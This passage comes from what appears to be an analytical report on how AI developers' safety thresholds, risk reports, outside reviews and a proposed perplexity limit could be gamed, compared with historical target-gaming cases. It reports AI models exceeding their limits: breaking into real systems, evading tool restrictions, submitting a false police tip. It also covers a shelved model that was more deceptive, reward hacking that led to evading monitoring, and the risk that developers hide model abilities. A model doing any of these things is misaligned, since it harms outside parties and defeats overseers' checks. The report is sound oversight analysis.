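The table gives this limit for 100 tasks, as a multiple of B.

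| Round | Limit with 5 tasks a round | Limit with 1 task a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| 34 | 2.52 | 1.01 |

The loss can't exceed B, because society's benefit is an average over tasks and two models can't differ by more than B on any of them. With five tasks a round, the limit passes B in the seventh round and is uninformative from then on. With one task a round, it stays informative until the 33rd. The limit is only an upper bound, so the real loss could be much smaller. In simulations based on results from a real benchmark, the loss kept growing when the evaluator always drew from the same pool, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks.

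Testing a model on fewer tasks makes its score noisier. If a model's results vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, a score based on one task has a standard deviation of 20 points, while an average over five tasks has one of about 9. The rankings on a leaderboard that tested one task at a time would change constantly, so buyers would have little use for it.

Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep looking for what its pool lacks, for example by studying reports of harm from models in use, and add tasks to fill the gaps. When the evaluator did this in their simulations, the loss peaked and then declined. Real evaluators may be too slow for this. HELM, the wider project that includes HELM Safety, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year.

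The game also leaves out most of what happened on Chatbot Arena. In the game, developers respond to a test by getting better at the tasks they expect, so it does not cover a company that submits one model and releases another, or that keeps the best of 27 scores. Secret tests could make such conduct harder to discover. LMArena did not publish how many private versions each company was testing, so Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of contests from the Chatbot Arena site to find out.

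## AI developers' risk thresholds, safety reports and published grades

AI developers largely produce their own safety indicators, except for benchmarks, many of which outsiders write. Each developer sets its own danger thresholds, tests its models against them and decides how much of the results to publish. Banks under Basel II also estimated their own risks, but they could not change the capital rules.

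### Who measures and what follows

Most frontier developers have a safety policy with thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, in which it estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future duties under the policy.

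California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will pick their auditors before they know the standards.

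The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas for the December 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, using published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

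| Indicator | Who measures | Who publishes | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in safety policies | The company | The company | Whatever the policy promises, which the company can amend |
| Risk reports | The company, sometimes with an outside reviewer | The company and the reviewer, after redactions | Criticism |
| *AI Safety Index* | A panel of experts | Future of Life Institute | Bad publicity |
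| State incident reports | The company | The state, in summary | Fines for not reporting, but none for the incident itself |
| Accord audits | An auditor the company hires | Not yet clear | No legal penalty |

The state laws punish a company for hiding an incident but not for having one, which partly offsets the kind of penalty police forces faced for honest recording. California will publish only anonymous totals, so nobody will be able to use them to rank companies. That removes one reason to game the reports, much as it did for the national school tests, but it also makes the reports less useful to anyone choosing between developers. California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It mainly covers deaths, injuries, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of a catastrophe, so companies must judge whether borderline cases count.

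A company can raise its *AI Safety Index* grade by publishing a better policy, whether or not its staff follow it. Nobody appears to have documented a company doing this, and a better policy may be a real improvement.

### Thresholds that moved

Companies have changed their thresholds and safeguards several times, sometimes shortly before they would have applied to a new model. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter "ASL-3" security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied the standard to a model. A month earlier, OpenAI had added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

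According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic also created a separate "frontier compliance framework", which critics consider weaker because it contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

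The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model did so well on the company's existing tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the next danger level. It relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote colleague.

By July 2026 the policy used the pace of progress. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if two things are true:

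1. It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this change alongside a new threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

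These changes may not all have been attempts to avoid crossing a threshold. Companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure such abilities, and a test that every new model passes has to be replaced. Anthropic also said it had met the new research threshold within about four months, so that threshold was a poor choice if the company wanted to avoid crossing one.

The change in version 3 is harder to defend as better measurement, because it altered the consequences of a bad result. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold has a strong reason to report that it is still below it. Weakening the promise makes it easier to report honestly, but the report then protects people less. Anthropic may have sincerely concluded that stopping alone would achieve little while rivals carried on. It also had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, and outsiders cannot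 tell from the public record which mattered more.

Outsiders could judge a revised threshold more easily if companies kept reporting results against the old one for a while. Koretz and colleagues learned a great deal from a similar comparison, in which they gave pupils a test their district had dropped about four years earlier.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one. METR said the practices it used for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Its reviews are therefore better at finding weak arguments than at detecting deception.

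Outside reviewers have found several weak arguments in developers' safety reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and said the evidence presented did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. It objected to a staff survey that had a small sample and poor framing, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. The miscounted answer favoured Anthropic, but a single error of this kind could easily be accidental.

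Anthropic has also revised reports during these reviews. It sent METR a new version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 three weeks after the first. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and recorded how its reviews differed. The revision looks more like honest correction than concealment.

Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the rise to recent cybersecurity incidents. The report also contained admissions that a company trying to improve its image would probably have left out. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in Mowshowitz's newsletter, covers a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. It also covers training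 that put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

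This last finding is evidence of selective reporting, at least in effect, because the public version would have given readers a better impression of the monitoring than the full version. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security reasons, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. These criticisms are fair, though METR's findings against Anthropic suggest that the ties have not stopped it from criticising the company. Google, Meta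 and OpenAI also took part, alongside Anthropic, in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

### An estimate just below two

Anthropic's public report in August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

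METR saw the private version during a much deeper investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received free use of Anthropic's models and no other compensation, but it did not get to try unreleased models.

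In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Using figures from the private report, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

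METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, gives a separate estimate. It compares how fast scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
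| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, and it matters only because the policy has a threshold at 2. In the English ambulance data, a spike at eight minutes showed that staff had altered response times, but Anthropic's estimate is a single number, so there is no distribution to check for a spike.

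The definition of the threshold also leaves room for honest disagreement. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, which meets the threshold on one reading of the second condition but not on another. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR used the average over 19 months. If the fastest rate was 10 per cent higher than METR's average, an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.7. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the investigation, thought the threshold had "already been crossed".

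Anthropic's public sentence in August matched its private best estimate, which supports the honest reading. But Anthropic also acknowledged privately that the true figure might be above 2, and it left this out of the public version. Trade secrets can explain why it withheld technical data, but it is hard to see how that acknowledgment would have helped a competitor. The omission made the company look more safely below its threshold than its own staff believed it was, whether or not anyone intended this.

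At the start of November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

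The announcement may have been a response to METR's findings, to newer models or to legal advice, since a company can be sued for misleading investors. The company also had conflicting incentives, because a low estimate keeps a safety policy from taking effect, while a high one lets the company show investors that it is improving its products quickly.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason METR did not endorse. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

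Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that the company's August report had understated the acceleration, which would have been the natural thing to redact if Anthropic had wanted to hide bad news. The stated reason for the redactions is also plausible, because details of how a leading company speeds up its research would help its rivals go faster, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic. But the same redactions would conceal any evidence that the acceleration was larger, or harder to stop, than the published figures suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as hinting that its unpublished case is stronger than its public one, and suggests that Congress ask to see the full report.

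Congress could do so without giving the details to competitors. Behn and colleagues tested what German banks had reported against loan records that bank supervisors held and the public could not see.

### Results before and after safety measures

Companies can also report selectively by choosing which version of a model to test. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation test results. Pre-mitigation tests measure what a model can do without safeguards, and post-mitigation tests measure whether the safeguarded model still helps with dangerous requests. The researchers found in July 2025 that most companies published only one kind. OpenAI had published both for its model o1. Anthropic had reported on versions that rarely refuse, Google had reported only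 post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and Meta had given little more than a one-sentence assurance about chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities can mislead without tests of its safeguards, and vice versa. A model may seem safe only because it knows too little to be dangerous, in which case its weak safeguards will matter once a more capable successor has them. Another model may refuse nearly every harmful request but be very dangerous if somebody steals it or finds a way around the refusals.

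Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
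| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The knowledge scores make o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying, while o1's refusals make it look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Readers need both columns to see that GPT-4o was the most dangerous of the four to release, and that o1 would be the more serious loss if somebody stole it or removed its safeguards. The models are old, and Bowen and colleagues stress that their cut-offs (60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance) are arbitrary.

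Publishing both results makes selective reporting harder, but a developer could still train a model specifically for either test. Publishing them could also help criminals identify which models are worth attacking. Bowen and colleagues would therefore let companies disclose, at a minimum, only whether a model exceeds a danger threshold, and would give government institutes access to the version without safeguards.

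### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, confirmed this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

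This is the best evidence that a safety indicator has restrained a frontier developer. The tests and the standard were OpenAI's own, so it could have relaxed the standard or quietly released the model with a warning. Instead it gave up a flagship release while competing with Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. In July several OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Another incident so soon afterwards would have been very damaging. The restraint was real, but these motives suggest that a developer with less to lose might have released the model.

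OpenAI had not always held back a model, even when it candidly reported a bad result. *AI #181* reports that the company classified an earlier Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its policy, while still planning to release it widely.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. It may have fixed the earlier model's tendency to deceive, or it may have trained the new model until it passed the same tests, which would be closer to coaching. A good score on those tests would fit either explanation. Independent testers could help tell which is right by giving both models tests that OpenAI had never used, but they would need access to GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved.

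### Anthropic's disclosures

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents that made its models look bad. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a testing partner's mistake had left them connected.

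In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a further set with internet access and a fourth break-in, from January, that an earlier search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this turned up nothing else as serious.

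The UK's AI Security Institute discovered another incident during its tests. Claude Mythos 5 went outside the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, taking actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, as is usual in such tests, so this pre-mitigation result does not show how often a model with safeguards would do the same.

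On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact. It notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

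Much of this looks like real openness. Many of the October cases would probably not have counted as critical incidents under California's law, but Anthropic published them anyway. It accepted that honest recording would make it look worse than a company that never searched its transcripts and so had nothing to announce.

Other facts fit a less flattering reading. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the fourth break-in only because it was preparing material for an outside reviewer. It also told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have been handled better. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was blaming its own security and two faults in the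 models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The first account may have been spin or an honest early mistake, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing what Anthropic's staff knew when they wrote it.

People affected by such incidents may not learn of them for months. In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

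## The proposal to limit AI training by a prediction score

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits for their models, based partly on how well the models predict text. No such limit exists yet, so nobody has gamed one. Critics began discussing how developers might game such a limit the day he published the idea, whereas most research on the older cases appeared years after the targets were introduced.

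### How the score works

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Developers then give it text it has not seen and note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how they turn these probabilities into a score:

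loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together, and lower is better. Raschka uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Correct next word | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
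| really | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Loss** | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| **Perplexity** | 7.4 | 4.6 |

The stronger model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. They calculate the loss on the model as it was before this stage, so nothing the model learns later affects the score. Letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

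Loss can still be a good guide to ability. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes did equally well on a range of tasks if they had the same loss. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. But the models compared all had the same training data, architecture and way of dividing text into tokens, and rival companies' models may differ in all three.

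### What Pachocki proposed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a modern AI model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. He therefore expects surprising new abilities to appear as loss falls. To support this, he published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. The table gives the main values reported by overfeed.news. The middle column converts each loss into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

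| Loss | Average probability | Model or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki does not know which abilities models will gain next, and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's auditing methods to get weaker, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to commit to a series of limits. They would not cross the first, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

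The proposed limit differs from the thresholds in company safety policies because it would be the same for every developer. It is not yet a rule that anyone could apply. Pachocki does not name anyone to judge whether a company has complied, and his colleagues said they were not making a specific proposal.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Scores are hard to compare between companies. They are not tied to the tests a developer would use to decide what precautions to take. They don't measure progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, since some text is unpredictable however good the model is.

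### The faster fall in 2026

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen material from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

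The size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later put it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published in his newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

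A sudden fall in loss also does not necessarily mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In a LessWrong comment (*gw's Shortform*), gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This seems a reasonable explanation for at least part of the fall. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its earlier decline was steadier.

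A bigger problem for the proposed limit is that two indexes of what models can do, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no matching break in 2026. Between 2023 and late 2025, by contrast, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the models improved a great deal through later training. Three METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that this ability can raise test results even when loss hardly changes. This remains a hypothesis, which METR published as a preliminary note.

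### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main evidence that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds comes from models already on the market. The table gives his figures as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic calculates, and higher scores are better.

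| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable by 12 points. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

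Anthropic has a stake in this argument and built the index. But Techkoll reports that Kaplan also found large gains on Epoch AI's index with almost no change in loss, and OpenAI's flat curve before 2026 supports the same conclusion. Pachocki had also raised the problem himself. He and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much it matters.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could move the score without changing what its model can do. His third is that a limit would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous kind of training. A model trained to earn rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developer did not intend. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the exchange, cites an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and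 evade monitoring, without being trained to do so.

### A reason to look less capable

Unlike a school or a hospital, a developer under Pachocki's limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it was, because the limit would delay a model that looked too good. Banks had a similar reason to report less risk than they were taking.

This makes gaming easier in one respect, because it is easier to hide an ability than to fake one. A pupil who can do long division can easily get the answer wrong on purpose. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a good score is that it has one.

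Companies now mostly have the opposite incentive, because customers and investors reward those whose models look capable. The scores that OpenAI and Anthropic have published may be flattering, but neither company had a limit to stay under when it measured them. The scores could therefore serve as a baseline if developers later adopt a limit.

Suppose a company's loss then stopped falling while its models kept getting better at real tasks. The company might be gaming the score, or it might be doing more reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. Independent tests of ability are a useful second measure, but an outsider could not tell from them which explanation was right. Commercial pressure gives some protection, because a company can hardly sell a model while hiding what it can do, but this does not help with models used only internally.

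Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, accept that developers could game a limit on perplexity. But they think it would be harder to game than a requirement to write a viable safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough), because perplexity is a concrete number. This seems right, because METR needed weeks inside Anthropic to assess the company's risk estimates, whereas an auditor with access to a model can recalculate its loss.

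Recalculating the score is not enough if a developer has already distorted what it means. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technically competent auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps to train the model slightly further to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. Auditors might still face honest borderline cases, such as a company that adopts a new pretraining method for good reasons and finds that its scores no longer mean what they used to. Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice flagrant gaming and that developers could then improve the standard.

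### Companies that divide text differently

Some errors would arise even if every developer were honest. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Loss is an average per token, so spreading the same text over more tokens lowers the loss.

Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200 over all the passage's tokens.

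| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Loss per token | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Loss per word | 1.20 | 1.20 |

A limit of 0.80 per token would stop company B but not company A, although their models are equally good. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens removes the difference. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would not be hard, and Manheim accepted that the proposal allowed for one. But Manheim objected that people making a good-faith effort at a common rule should not leave their rivals to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

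Which text to use is still an open question. Each company has measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can currently compare only the slopes of the curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared test set.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that loss can also rank two models wrongly on the same text. For example, suppose two models each make ten choices between two possible tokens. The first gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 every time, so its first choice is always right and its loss is 0.51. The second gives the correct token 0.99 nine times and 0.4 once. It is less accurate because it gets one choice wrong, but its loss is only 0.10 because it was very confident about the rest. Averaging over a large body of text should make such reversals rarer between models that differ a lot, but a limit may have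 to distinguish between models that differ by one or two hundredths.

### Which objections concern gaming

Only some of these problems would be gaming as older institutions practised it.

| Objection | Kind of problem |
|---|---|
| Loss leaves out abilities gained through reinforcement learning | Measurement error |
| A limit would push effort into reinforcement learning | Output distortion |
| A developer could move the score without changing the model's ability | Misreporting |
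| Companies divide text into tokens differently | Measurement error |
| The test material is small and differs between companies | Measurement error |
| Developers would keep finding better training methods and save them for later | Closest to output distortion |

A developer facing a limit on loss would move effort from pretraining to work that the limit does not cover. This output distortion would come from a penalty instead of a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this, since a limit acts like a negative reward on one of several tasks. Whether the shift does harm depends on how dangerous the other tasks are, which Kaplan and Pachocki have not settled.

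The last objection in the table is about what would happen when a limit ended. A company could obey the limit and still collect better training methods, much as Soviet managers kept secret reserves for a bad month. It could then catch up very quickly once the others relaxed the limit, or if it decided to break the limit itself. Anyone who stole the methods could also use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every plan for slowing AI has some version of this problem, but they think the time gained would usually be worth it.

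Of these objections, the one about reinforcement learning has the best evidence, because the gap between loss and ability has already appeared in real models. The problem with tokens is probably the easiest to fix. Nobody can show how much developers would deliberately manipulate the score until a limit gives them a reason to try.

### What the critics would do instead

Kaplan would track several measures, covering models' overall ability, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and others, and says Anthropic will keep working with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let evaluators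 from several organisations work inside it and monitor such figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to AI's share of development work and to whether monitoring is improving.

Larsen and colleagues would accept the perplexity limit as proposed if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but would much prefer one that also restricted the search for better pretraining methods. They warn that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. Manheim thinks the perplexity of a pretrained model is harder to game than most alternatives, but would first stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

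In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls perplexity easy to game and prefers caps on computing power or, failing that, compulsory delays before companies deploy new models. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks perplexity is a better basis for a limit than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on loss would at least partly capture those gains, which a cap on computing power would miss.

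Some of the alternatives would be easier for developers to game than loss. For example, a company reporting the share of its research done by AI has to decide what counts as research and how to credit work that people and models did together. It could make either decision in its own favor, and an auditor would find that harder to dispute than a miscalculated loss.

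## What the cases share and what they predict for AI developers

The table compares the older cases with what has happened so far to AI indicators. It leaves out the proposed limit on perplexity, which no developer has yet had to meet.

| Case | Who produced the data | What was at stake | Main form of gaming | How it came to light | Second measure | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
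| Soviet plans | Factories and farms | Bonuses and careers | Misreporting, output distortion, ratchet effect | Complaints and party investigations | Rarely | Yes, large |
| US school tests | Test companies, though teachers often gave the tests | Jobs, school closures, pupils repeating a year | Coaching | Researchers compared tests and analysed answers | Yes | Some, mainly in mathematics |
| New York crime | Police | Commanders' posts | Misreporting | An officer's recordings, a survey of retired officers | For murder and car theft | Yes, large |
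| Crime in England and Wales | Police | Performance targets | Misreporting, mixed with error | Household survey, whistle-blower, inspection | Yes | Yes, for most types of crime |
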